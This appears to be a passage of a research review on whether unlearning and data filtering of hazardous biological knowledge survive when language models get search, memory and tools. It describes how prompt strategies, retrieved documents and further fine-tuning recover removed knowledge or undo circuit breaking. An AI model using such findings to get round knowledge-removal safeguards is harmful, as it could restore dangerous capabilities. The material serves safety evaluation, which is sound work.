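AI companies face the same problem when they test a model before release. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to stricter safety measures for Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. A trial with ten people in each group and a pass-or-fail result can reliably detect only something like a jump in the pass rate from 10% to 60%. Graded scores carry more information, but a trial of that size can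 still miss differences that matter.

A result that is not statistically significant shouldn't reassure a developer much. OpenAI notes about its own trial that conventional tests mainly guard against false alarms, but missing a real effect may be much worse when judging a dangerous model. A developer should ask whether the system would still be acceptable if the true effect were as large as the top of the confidence interval.

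### What the trials leave open about knowledge removal

None of the four trials reports using a model with hazardous knowledge removed, with or without search. The models also differed in web access and safeguards, so the trials are hard to compare even for ordinary models.

| Trial | Could the models search the web? | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Not specified; teams used a custom chat interface | On |
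| OpenAI | No | No refusals for experts; normal safeguards for students |
| Hong and colleagues | Not specified | Safety classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, through one tool | On |

A model may still refuse requests when its safety classifiers are switched off. The safeguards in the computer trial don't seem to have been much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. But that figure comes from software that classified participants' written comments, and it includes anyone who didn't mention the subject. The same software recorded refusals by a model for 22% of participants in the group without models, so its labels are clearly unreliable.

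OpenAI's trial comes closest to measuring what a model contributes from its weights, because its GPT-4 had no tools. But participants could still paste web pages from their browser into the conversation. In the computer trial, people could use Google's Deep Research once an hour alongside ordinary chatbots. The 4.16 figure therefore reflects both the models' own knowledge and what Deep Research found, and doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if the models had never learned the subject.

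On one long virology problem in that trial, every participant received the most important scientific paper at the start. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of a model's usual benefit may come from finding the right text, which a model with knowledge removed might also do if it could search. Models working alone on the same problem, with web access but without the paper, consistently found the relevant literature.

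This evidence is weak because only about 15 people attempted the task and the organisers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. The models that found the literature also still had all their knowledge, which may have helped them choose what to search for.

Removing knowledge from a model can only take away help that the full model provides, so if mid-2025 models barely helped novices complete the core laboratory tasks, removal could not have reduced completions by much. Such a small change would also be hard to detect in a trial, since distinguishing a 10% success rate from 9% requires about 13,500 people per group.

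Written problems are a more practical place to start because the full model has a larger effect on them. If accuracy were 17% with the full model and removing knowledge cut it to 11%, halving the uplift, a trial with one question per person would need about 520 people per group. Having each person answer many questions under every condition, as the ten novices did with two conditions, could reduce that number considerably. Both models would need the same search tool, with a record of what each retrieved. The trial could then show whether novices did worse with the model that had knowledge removed because it found poorer sources or because it made poorer use of the same ones.

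## Testing an unlearned model together with its tools

In automated runs, an agent answers a fixed set of questions and software scores the answers. These runs are cheap enough to repeat for every version of a model. They can measure how much of the removed knowledge the system still gives out, but not uplift, because nobody tries to use the answers.

A sound test goes in this order:

1. Write down everything the system can access.
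2. Run the original model and the unlearned model, each with and without tools.
3. Use a frozen document collection so that others can repeat the test, then the live web for realism.
4. Score the forget set (questions about what should be gone) and the retain set (questions about what should remain) separately.
5. Log every tool call, empty answer and refusal.

### What the system can access

A search agent's score depends on much more than its model. *SimpleWikiSearch* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) lists what a tester should specify for an agent that searches Wikipedia: the date of the Wikipedia copy, how the tester cleaned it and split it into passages, the search method, the format of the tool calls and results, and the rule for submitting an answer. Published tests often omit some of these.

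Small changes to the list of tools can affect the result. Chen and colleagues swapped several of an unlearned agent's search tools for others of the same type, such as one web search service for another, without changing the model. The agent's score on the forget set fell from 68.6 to 64.0, and the share of questions on which it used a tool fell from 76.6% to 69.8%.

The list should also cover anything the agent stores. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that agents' memory systems mostly fail to delete information on request, and it warns that caches, logs and external services can keep copies too. A tester should clear these between questions, or the agent may answer one question with something it looked up for another.

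### Four runs, and preferably six

The basic comparison needs four scores on the forget set, where a higher score means the system revealed more of the target knowledge.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | B₀ | B₁ |
| Unlearned model | U₀ | U₁ |

Unlearning lowers the score by B₀ − U₀ without tools and by B₁ − U₁ with them. The share of the protection that survives the tools is therefore:

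share surviving = (B₁ − U₁) / (B₀ − U₀)

The share is 100% if unlearning lowers the score by as many points with tools as without, and zero if the unlearned agent scores as high as the original agent.

The rise in the unlearned model's score when it gets tools, U₁ − U₀, exaggerates how much of the unlearning the tools have undone, because tools also help the original model, often with facts it never knew. B₁ should therefore be reported as well.

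Two more runs test each model in the agent software with its tools switched off. The instructions for an agent differ from those for a model that simply answers questions, and this difference alone can change the score. When Chen and colleagues ran this test, the original model's score rose from 57.7 to 62.2 without tools, while the unlearned model's rose only from 44.6 to 45.8.

### Frozen collections and the live web

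Search rankings and web pages change, so a tester who repeats a test on the live web a month later may get a different score from the same model. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) argues for a fixed collection of documents for this reason, and adds that testers can't separate the search engine's contribution from the model's unless they control the documents. Testers can also delete documents from a fixed collection and see the effect, which they can't do on the web.

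But a small collection may be nothing like the web. The one Lin and colleagues built for their benchmark, AUBench, has 800 pages. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers search over frozen collections at the scale of the web. One comes from a 2022 crawl of about 10 billion pages and includes a selection of roughly 200 million that people are most likely to find useful. Even a collection that large goes out of date, and it won't contain everything a determined user could reach.

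A less obvious problem with testing on the live web is that the test's questions and answers may be posted there. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents answering public medical benchmarks. On one benchmark, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. On another, Google's Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions. Once an agent found a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time, and it often abandoned its own reasoning to copy that answer. The effect on overall scores was smaller, at most about 4%.

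In a test of unlearning, such leaks make recovery look easier than it is. An agent that finds the answer key to a multiple-choice test learns which option to pick but may know nothing more about the subject. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, open search logs and private or newly written questions. For a live test, private questions are probably the most important, because a tester can't remove questions that are already on the web.

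### Scores and logs

Each scoring rule has its own blind spots. Chen and colleagues use ROUGE-L recall for questions about famous people. It finds the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference answer share in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the reference answer. Extra words cost nothing, so a response that lists several guesses gets full marks if one is right. Lin and colleagues use token-level F1, which does penalise extra words:

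F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the response + words in the reference)

But F1 gives some credit for ordinary words that any answer on the topic would contain. In one example, an agent answered a question about one invented author by describing the life of another, and still scored 16.9%. A tester needs to know what a completely wrong answer typically scores before concluding much from a low average. Having people check a sample of the answers also helps.

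The log should record the whole run, including the queries, the results returned and the final response. Evaluators can then see whether the agent searched, whether the search returned the answer and whether the agent used it. These cases need different fixes, and an average score doesn't distinguish them.

### A worst-case condition

Lin and colleagues judge an agent by its worst case, using the recoverability measure Rec(A) = sup E[S(τ)]. Written out in full, the measure is:

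Rec_f(A) = sup over c ∈ C and α ∈ P of E over x ~ Q_f of [ S_f(τ_A(x; c, α)) ]

- A is the whole agent, meaning the model, its memory, its tools and the policy that governs when it uses them.
- x is a question, and Q_f is the distribution of questions about the target knowledge (f stands for "forget").
- c is a condition under which the agent answers, such as with search or without it, and C is the set of conditions in the test.
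- α is a strategy for getting the answer out, such as a way of wording the prompt, and P is the set of strategies that the test permits.
- τ_A(x; c, α) is the trajectory that results from question x under that condition and strategy.
- S_f, E and sup mean the same as in the short form: a score for how much the trajectory gives away, an average over the questions and, in effect, a maximum.

Unlearning turns the agent A into a new agent A⁻. It succeeds if both of these hold:

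Rec_f(A⁻) ≤ ε_f

Util_r(A) − Util_r(A⁻) ≤ ε_r

Util_r is the agent's average usefulness on the retain questions. The tester chooses ε_f, the most leakage they will accept, and ε_r, the most usefulness they are willing to lose.

The choice of strategies greatly affects the result. Chen and colleagues tested an unlearned agent that scored 68.6 on the forget set with the ordinary prompt, then added instructions to each prompt. Telling the agent to retrieve information before answering raised the score to 89.9, while telling it to reproduce the search output word for word lowered the score to 62.2, although both instructions made it use a tool every time. A tester who used only the ordinary prompt would have missed 21 points of leakage. Another instruction might raise the score further, so any measured maximum is only a lower bound on the true worst case.

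The condition also has a flaw when the subject is dangerous, because it uses the worst strategy but averages over the questions. An agent that fully reveals one fact out of 200 and nothing about the others has an average of 0.5%, and would pass almost any threshold. That may be acceptable for an author's biography, but not if the one fact is the step that everyone else gets stuck on, so a developer should also look at the worst individual questions.

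### How much forgetting survives search

Chen and colleagues provide the most useful measurements so far, because they ran both the original and the unlearned models with and without tools. They used two existing benchmarks. RWKU asks about famous people, through fill-in-the-blank questions, direct questions and adversarial questions worded to draw out the answer. The part of MUSE they used asks about the *Harry Potter* books. The agents could search the web, open pages and search local databases about the same people and books.

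Their main unlearning method was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely than they were before. For a question x and an unwanted answer y, it minimises the average of this loss:

L = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)])

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model being trained gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the training eases off.

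At the start the two probabilities are equal, and training pushes the answer's probability down at full strength. The push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.2, the value Chen and colleagues used for RWKU, an answer that has become a thousand times less likely gets about 40% of the original push. Gradient ascent, an older method, keeps pushing at full strength however unlikely the answer becomes, which can wreck the model.

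On RWKU, NPO cut the forget score of Qwen-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 57.7 to 44.6 without tools, but only from 74.6 to 68.6 with them. The reduction with tools was about 46% of the reduction without them (6.0 points versus 13.1). On the larger Qwen-3-8B, NPO looked far more effective without tools, cutting the score from 58.2 to 28.3. With tools, it cut the score only from 86.7 to 86.0, about 2% of the reduction without them. Chen and colleagues don't report these percentages, which are calculated here from their scores.

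| Benchmark and model | Without tools | With tools | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 → 44.6 | 74.6 → 68.6 | 46% |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 → 35.1 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 42% |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 → 28.3 | 86.7 → 86.0 | 2% |
| MUSE, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 → 9.7 | 43.3 → 29.8 | 48% |
| MUSE, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 → 10.0 | 34.9 → 32.9 | 26% |

In every row, tools undid more than half of the protection. They also raised every unlearned model's score above that of the original model without tools, except for Qwen-3-4B on MUSE.

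For Qwen-3-8B, tools masked the damage from unlearning as well as the benefit. Without tools, NPO cut the model's score on neighbouring questions, which cover related facts it was supposed to keep, from 69.5 to 45.1. With tools, the unlearned model scored 80.7 on those questions and the original scored 79.3.

### How far to trust the shares

The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern, partly because they depend on the baseline. If both models run inside the agent software from the start, with tools off and then on, NPO lowers Qwen-3-4B's score by 16.4 points without tools (62.2 to 45.8) and by the same 6.0 points with them. The share of the drop that remains with tools is then about 37% instead of 46%. This comparison is fairer because only the tools change, but Chen and colleagues report it for only one model.

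The overall score also mixes very different results. For Qwen-3-4B, the shares by type of question are:

| Type of question | Reduction without tools | Reduction with tools | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | 19.2 | 14.3 | 74% |
| Direct | 27.7 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Adversarial | 6.1 | 4.2 | 69% |

Almost no protection remained on direct questions, the kind most people would ask. The overall figure looks better partly because adversarial questions seem to count for about 60% of it, judging by how the scores combine.

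The 2% for Qwen-3-8B combines large differences that almost cancel out. With tools, the unlearned model did much better than the original on direct questions (92.9 against 67.9) and fill-in-the-blank questions (87.5 against 69.6), but worse on adversarial ones (81.9 against 95.7). It is odd that unlearning a subject would make an agent 25 points better at answering direct questions about it. The unlearned model may have searched more often because it was less confident in its answers. Chen and colleagues do find that unlearning generally makes agents use tools more on the forget set. The differences could also be due to chance.

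The share also depends on the unlearning method. On Qwen-3-4B, it is about 48% for a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know. It is above 100% for gradient ascent and for direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer made-up answers, because unlearning with these methods lowered the score slightly more with tools than without. After gradient ascent, tools raised the score on direct questions by less than 2 points, from 38.1 to 39.8, while the original model gained almost 25 points. Yet on adversarial questions about the same people, the unlearned agent did as well as the original agent. It could evidently use retrieved text about them, so perhaps it didn't search when the question was direct. Logs broken down by question type would show whether it did.

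Chen and colleagues used the first 100 people in RWKU, but they don't report how many questions each score is based on, and they give no error bars. The only count they give is 47 forget questions for Stephen King. If all 100 people had about that many, each score would be based on about 4,700 questions. Counting each answer as simply right or wrong, the 95% margin of error on the 6.0-point reduction would then be about 1.8 points, so the reduction would be distinguishable from zero. The 0.7-point reduction for Qwen-3-8B would not be, since its margin would be about 1.4 points. If a score were based on only 47 questions, the margin would be about 18 points, and even the 6.0-point reduction could easily be chance. Asking both models the same questions narrows these margins, but having many questions about each person widens them, since answers about one person tend to be right or wrong together.

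A developer can estimate the uncertainty in a comparison between models with little extra work. Lin and colleagues compared models on the same 200 questions and recalculated the difference on 2,000 random resamples of those questions. On one model, the unlearning method NPO lowered the forget score by 22.9 points, with a 95% interval from 20.6 to 25.2. This interval leaves out a source of uncertainty, because the 200 questions cover only ten authors.

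### When tools lower every score

In AUBench, tools seemed to have the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors from an earlier benchmark, TOFU. They then made the models unlearn ten of the authors, which gives a forget set of 200 questions and a retain set of 3,800. The frozen web collection comes from the same authors' profiles.

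The tests covered three unlearning methods, which all make the unwanted answers less likely but differ in how they protect everything else. Gradient difference (GD) keeps training the model on the right answers to retained questions. The KL method keeps the model's word-by-word predictions on retained text close to the original model's. NPO reduces the pressure on unwanted answers as they become unlikely. Each cell in the table gives the forget score and then the retain score.

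| Model and method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, GD | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
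| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Search lowered all twelve scores. On average, the forget score fell from 29.7 to 12.9 and the retain score from 34.9 to 17.3. The drop in retain scores shows that the agents had become worse at answering questions in general, which a developer who looked only at the forget set might mistake for better forgetting.

For Qwen, much of the problem was that the agent gave empty answers. With search, the GD model left 58% of the forget questions and 53% of the retain questions blank. If each blank answer scored zero, the model averaged about 10 on the forget questions it did answer, compared with 4.1 across all of them. The same correction raises the KL model's score from 14.9 to about 20, above the 16.8 it scored without search, so its apparent improvement in forgetting came entirely from blank answers.

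Llama, by contrast, never left an answer blank with search. Its GD and KL versions called the tool on 96% of forget questions but still scored only about 16 or 17, roughly the same as the answer about the wrong author. Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning left the model with knowledge that conflicted with the search results. A simpler possibility is that the tool returned poor results, or that the model would have handled the results badly even without unlearning. Running the original model with the same tool would distinguish these explanations, but Lin and colleagues tested the original models only without memory or tools. For the same reason, nobody can calculate a surviving share from AUBench or check the second part of the benchmark's success condition for a complete agent.

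Giving a model tools can change which unlearning method works best. On Qwen, the KL method had the lowest forget score of the three methods, 16.8, when the model answered from its weights alone, but the highest, 36.9, when it had both memory and search. A developer who chose the method by the usual closed-book test would have ended up with the agent that leaked the most. On Llama, NPO had the lowest score in both cases.

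Search can't be the cause of the reversal, since the KL agent called the search tool on only 0.5% of the forget questions. The remaining explanations are the memory and the longer prompt, which may have brought out facts that were still in the weights. It is hard to tell which is right, because Lin and colleagues describe their materials inconsistently. They describe the web collection as covering all 200 authors, but according to a figure caption, neither the memory nor the collection contains the forgotten ones. The scores fit the caption somewhat better, because memory raised the average retain score by about 22 points and the average forget score by only 4. If the caption is right, the search runs did not test whether an agent could look up what it had forgotten, because the collection didn't contain that information.

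### Forgetting or a broken agent

A low forget score with tools can mean that the unlearned agent doesn't give out the target knowledge, or that it doesn't work. If it does as well on the retain set as the original agent with the same tools, it works in general, but it may still be broken on the forgotten subject.

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) reported this fault. They made models unlearn invented authors from TOFU, then asked about those authors with the correct answer in the prompt. A language model graded the responses from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.84 after unlearning with NPO, but 0.05 after unlearning with RMU, the method Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP. The RMU model was about as useful in general as the NPO model (0.59 against 0.60), and by the usual measures it had the best balance of forgetting and usefulness. A smaller model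 unlearned with RMU scored zero and answered with strings of repeated word fragments.

Some unlearning damages a model's ability to use text about a subject as well as its memory of it. An agent built on the RMU model would probably score near zero on the forget set even if its search returned the right page every time. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Peng and colleagues have in mind people who supply their own documents and expect the model to use them. A developer removing hazardous knowledge might be pleased that the model can't use hazardous text, but should know that the score reflects this inability. Peng and colleagues restored the ability by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the model's answers close to the original's when the relevant text is in the prompt. The RMU score rose from 0.05 to 0.97, while the model still couldn't answer from memory.

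Every test of an unlearned agent should include an open-book run, in which the model is given the relevant text instead of having to search for it. If the model answers correctly in this run but fails as an agent, the problem is in how it searches. If it fails even with the text, better search won't help.

Another useful test keeps the search tool but removes the documents that contain the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with six ordinary models that had not been unlearned. Without tools, they solved 26.1% of the questions on average, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. With a search tool that could return only unhelpful documents, they solved 6.2%. One model fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Failed searches had led the models to miss questions that they could answer from memory.

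This could also explain AUBench's low scores. A poor search tool can make an agent look as if it has forgotten something when its weights still hold the answer. A high score in the run without the answers is still informative, because the agent must be getting them from somewhere other than its collection, most likely its weights. A low score proves little by itself, so the tester should compare it with the score without tools.

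*LiveBrowseComp* also traced where the agents' queries came from. In every model it examined, more than half of the queries started from an idea that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. Even when a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it less than a third of the time. Removing knowledge might therefore weaken an agent's searches, because the model would have fewer ideas about where to look. This could explain why some protection survives in Chen and colleagues' results. The effect would probably matter more for questions that take many steps than for ones that name the person they are about.

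The patterns below are a starting point for diagnosis. "Low" and "high" are relative to the original agent with the same tools.

| Forget score | What else the test shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Retain score is also low | The agent or its search tool works badly |
| Low | Many empty answers | The model fails to finish its runs |
| Low | Many refusals, mostly on the forget set | The model declines, and another prompt may change that |
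| Low | Few tool calls | The model isn't looking, and an instruction to search may change that |
| Low | Open-book answers are also wrong | The model can't or won't use text on the subject |
| Low | Retain and open-book scores are normal, and instructions to search don't help | Unlearning has held up against these tools |
| High | The logs show the answer in the search results | The agent looked it up |
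| High | The score stays high with the answers removed from the collection | The knowledge is still in the weights |

A developer can repair some of these faults but then has to run the test again, because the repair may raise the agent's forget score. For example, an agent that fails to look something up because it formats its tool calls incorrectly is safe only until somebody fixes the formatting.

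### What the test questions are about

None of these measurements of unlearned agents involves hazardous knowledge. RWKU uses public figures, the MUSE questions use novels, and TOFU and AUBench use authors who don't exist. The models are also small, with at most about 8 billion weights.

Knowledge of the subjects in these tests is probably easier to recover than hazardous knowledge. A question about Stephen King usually names him, a single web page often contains the answer, and the answer is a few words long. Chen and colleagues also gave their agents a database of summaries about famous people. Hazardous knowledge may be much harder to find and piece together. But the best current models are far better at research than the ones in these tests, so a developer shouldn't assume that 46%, or any other share from a small model, will carry over to them.

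## What a data-filtered model can do with hazardous text it retrieves

*Deep Ignorance* is the closest test so far of whether a model can follow a technical text about a dangerous subject it wasn't trained on, which can't be tested with questions about novelists. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the paper in August 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford researchers. O'Brien and colleagues kept most writing about biological threats out of their models' training data, then put some of it in the prompt to see what the models could do with it.

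### Training the models

The experiment used several models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half richer material, mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. All the models had the same design and training settings, so differences between their scores should come from the filter.

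To build the blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers collected for WMDP as examples of proxy knowledge. A second pass kept only terms relevant to biological risk, leaving 6,178. In tests, the list caught 98% of proxy documents, but roughly half the documents it flagged were harmless.

The strong filter deleted every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of documents in the first stage of training and 9.4% in the last. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the last stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them, so only 5.0% were removed. Even the weak filter removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

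### What the filtered models didn't know

The table gives closed-book accuracy on three versions of WMDP's biology questions and on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on each.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Without the easily guessed questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| Options never shown side by side | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
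| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as close to random chance. This holds when the models never see the answer options together, but in the second row they score about nine points above chance.

A filtered model that scores 34% could be getting most of those nine extra points from clues in the answer options rather than from knowledge. To find the easily guessed questions, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models only the answer options, and removed the 405 questions that all three got right. Their figures imply that these models could still answer between 27% and 34% of the remaining 868 questions from the options alone.

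The filter might also have removed so many quiz-like documents that the models were worse at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Each gained about two points on the biology questions, so the gap between them stayed the same.

### Putting the knowledge back by training

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on WMDP's collection of 24,453 biothreat-related papers. The training went through the collection twice, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. One run took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's.

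The filtered models did learn something from the extra training, so Casper overstates the result in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, by saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more careful, noting that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms and that anyone who can run 100 could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

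The announcement also leaves out the study's least encouraging result, which is the one that matters most for a system with search.

### The open-book test

WMDP's questions don't come with passages to read, so O'Brien and colleagues made a new test. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the same biothreat collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a four-option question from each. Each question had to be answerable from the abstract but make sense to someone who hadn't seen it. To make guessing harder, they told Claude which letter should be correct and asked it not to make the correct option the longest. Each model took the test closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

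The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. O'Brien and colleagues show the scores only as a chart, so the exact size of the small remaining gap is unpublished. They suggest that the best answers draw on both the weights and the context, which would leave a filtered model at a slight disadvantage even when the context contains the answer.

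How impressive this is depends on how hard the questions were, which the paper leaves unclear. It describes them as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but the prompt to Claude asked for challenging, PhD-level questions that would take deep understanding and solid background knowledge. If the questions were easy, the test shows that filtered models can pick a stated fact out of a short text, and if they were hard, it shows that the models can also reason about a subject they hardly know. The questions seem more likely to have been easy, because even the unfiltered model got fewer than half of the MMLU questions right and would probably have struggled with a real PhD-level exam.

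A model could also do well by matching words. If only the correct option uses terms from the abstract, a model can choose it without understanding the option or the abstract. A developer who repeats the test should write wrong options that also use terms from the abstract, and ask for some answers in the model's own words.

Even on the most modest interpretation, this is a problem for a developer who relies on filtering alone, because the model could still use the facts the filter had removed once someone supplied them.

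### What circuit breaking added

O'Brien and colleagues got a very different result when they added circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's processing of text on an unwanted subject. It adds a small set of trainable weights at several layers of the finished model, in this case six. Let h be the original model's activations at one of these layers and h′ the activations after the change. In the method's original form, training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

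forget loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖, on harmless text

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The forget loss therefore pushes the activations on harmful text towards a right angle with their old direction. The retain loss, as in RMU, measures how far the activations on harmless text have moved.

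Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving correct answers even when the abstract was in the prompt. This fits the method, which trains the model to scramble the kind of activations that an abstract about a biological threat produces, whether the text comes from a user, a search or the model's own output. RMU had a similar effect in tests by Peng and colleagues.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a variant of circuit breaking that adds latent adversarial training, in which an automated attacker alters the model's activations during training to try to restore the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to resist. This variant performed about as well overall as plain circuit breaking, and somewhat better against certain prompt-based attacks.

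Filtering and circuit breaking make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Further training quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores. Filtered models did better on the biology questions when the prompt included 16 other questions with their answers, but adding circuit breaking prevented this improvement. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with retrieved text.

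For a company that keeps its weights private and doesn't let customers train the model further, circuit breaking looks like a useful addition to data filtering. But the study didn't test whether the models could still read harmless papers on nearby subjects, because all 1,000 abstracts in its open-book test came from the biothreat collection. MMLU scores hardly changed, but MMLU doesn't test this ability either. A hospital researcher who uploads a paper on vaccine safety needs a model that can understand it. Before adding circuit breaking, a developer should run the same open-book test on ordinary medical abstracts.

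O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company might prefer to keep a filtered model's ability to use hazardous text it retrieves. The company could train one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a database of sensitive material only for users it trusts. This arrangement would depend on the same ability that undermines filtering in a system with open search.

### When a retrieved text can replace missing knowledge

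O'Brien and colleagues compare their open-book test to a search system with perfect retrieval. The model always gets the right passage, with nothing misleading or contradictory beside it. An agent working by itself has to find the passage first. It may also have to choose between sources that disagree, follow a document much longer than an abstract, and work out things the document doesn't mention. There is little evidence on how well a filtered model would do these things, and most of it is indirect.

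A model that has never read about a subject may not know which terms to search for. This could matter a lot, because *LiveBrowseComp* found that agents often base their searches on their own ideas. But a filter rarely removes all of a subject's vocabulary. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* let through any document with only one listed term, so the filtered models had probably seen many of the terms in training. An introductory page may also contain the terms that lead to the specialist literature, and an expert user can type them in. Missing vocabulary will probably slow an agent down more often than it stops one, and it will matter most when the user is also a novice.

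**Judging sources that disagree.** Filtering puts the model in roughly the position of a novice with a browser. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, then trained simple classifiers on the models' activations. These classifiers could tell medical text from other text almost as well as classifiers trained on an unfiltered model's activations, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model might similarly recognise the general subject of two papers without grasping which one bears on the question.

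A data-filtered model would still have clues to whether retrieved text is reliable that don't depend on knowing the subject, such as the date of a paper, where it appeared and whether other sources agree. These would often be enough to catch an isolated mistake, but they wouldn't help with an error that many websites have copied from each other.

Ordinary models do seem able to use the right document when it is mixed with others. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) gave models harmful questions with retrieved documents. Every model gave the most harmful responses when one of the documents contained the harmful answer, and the fewest when the documents were irrelevant. Even Wikipedia documents could have this effect. One model was the third safest without retrieval but the least safe when the documents were relevant. However, these models' training data hadn't been filtered for the subject, so they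 may have recognised the right answer because they already knew it. The harmfulness rate depends on both a model's ability and its willingness to answer.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words. Most research papers are several times longer, so these models couldn't have read one in full. Abstracts are also the easiest part of a paper to use. They usually give the findings and leave the details of the method to the methods section, which may refer to other papers. A good score on abstracts is therefore evidence that a filtered model can retrieve findings, but it is little evidence that the model can do the same with procedures.

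Some evidence suggests that a thorough enough filter would make long documents hard for a model to follow. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, the models repeated medical words from the questions but almost always used them wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A model this confused might struggle with a medical paper even if it had the whole text. But these models were very small by current standards, and they answered without any reference text. A paper or textbook chapter that defined its terms might have cleared up some of the confusion.

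How well a model can use retrieved text probably depends on how much general background the filter leaves. O'Brien and colleagues targeted a narrow part of biology and kept most of the rest, which would have helped their models read the abstracts. Rathi and Radford removed nearly all of medicine. Broader filtering should make retrieved text less useful to the model, but it also removes more of what legitimate users want.

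A filter could do the most good when the model has to fill in details that the retrieved text leaves out, because a search can't return something that nobody wrote down. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models beat experts with internet access on practical virology. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) also reports that experts with internet access averaged only 22.1% on what appears to be the same test. So models seem to hold some practical knowledge that experts can't easily look up, and a filter might remove it without search restoring it.

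This is only suggestive. The experts in that trial had little time, and a search agent with more time might find things they missed. A capable model might also work out the missing step from general science, which a narrow filter leaves in the training data.

The Amazon evaluation also uses a better test, ProtocolQA. Each of its 108 questions contains a laboratory procedure with one mistake, and the model has to say how to fix it. As in an open-book test, the model is given the relevant text, but the text doesn't contain the answer. If a filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one on abstracts but much worse on faulty procedures in the filtered subject, that would be good evidence that retrieval can supply facts without the skill to use them.

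### What might change with larger models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size. The unfiltered model got 52.8% of WMDP's biology questions right, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model only slightly larger, got 72.4%. The *Deep Ignorance* models worked only with text, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't train them to hold conversations or act as agents, so they couldn't have usefully run their own searches.

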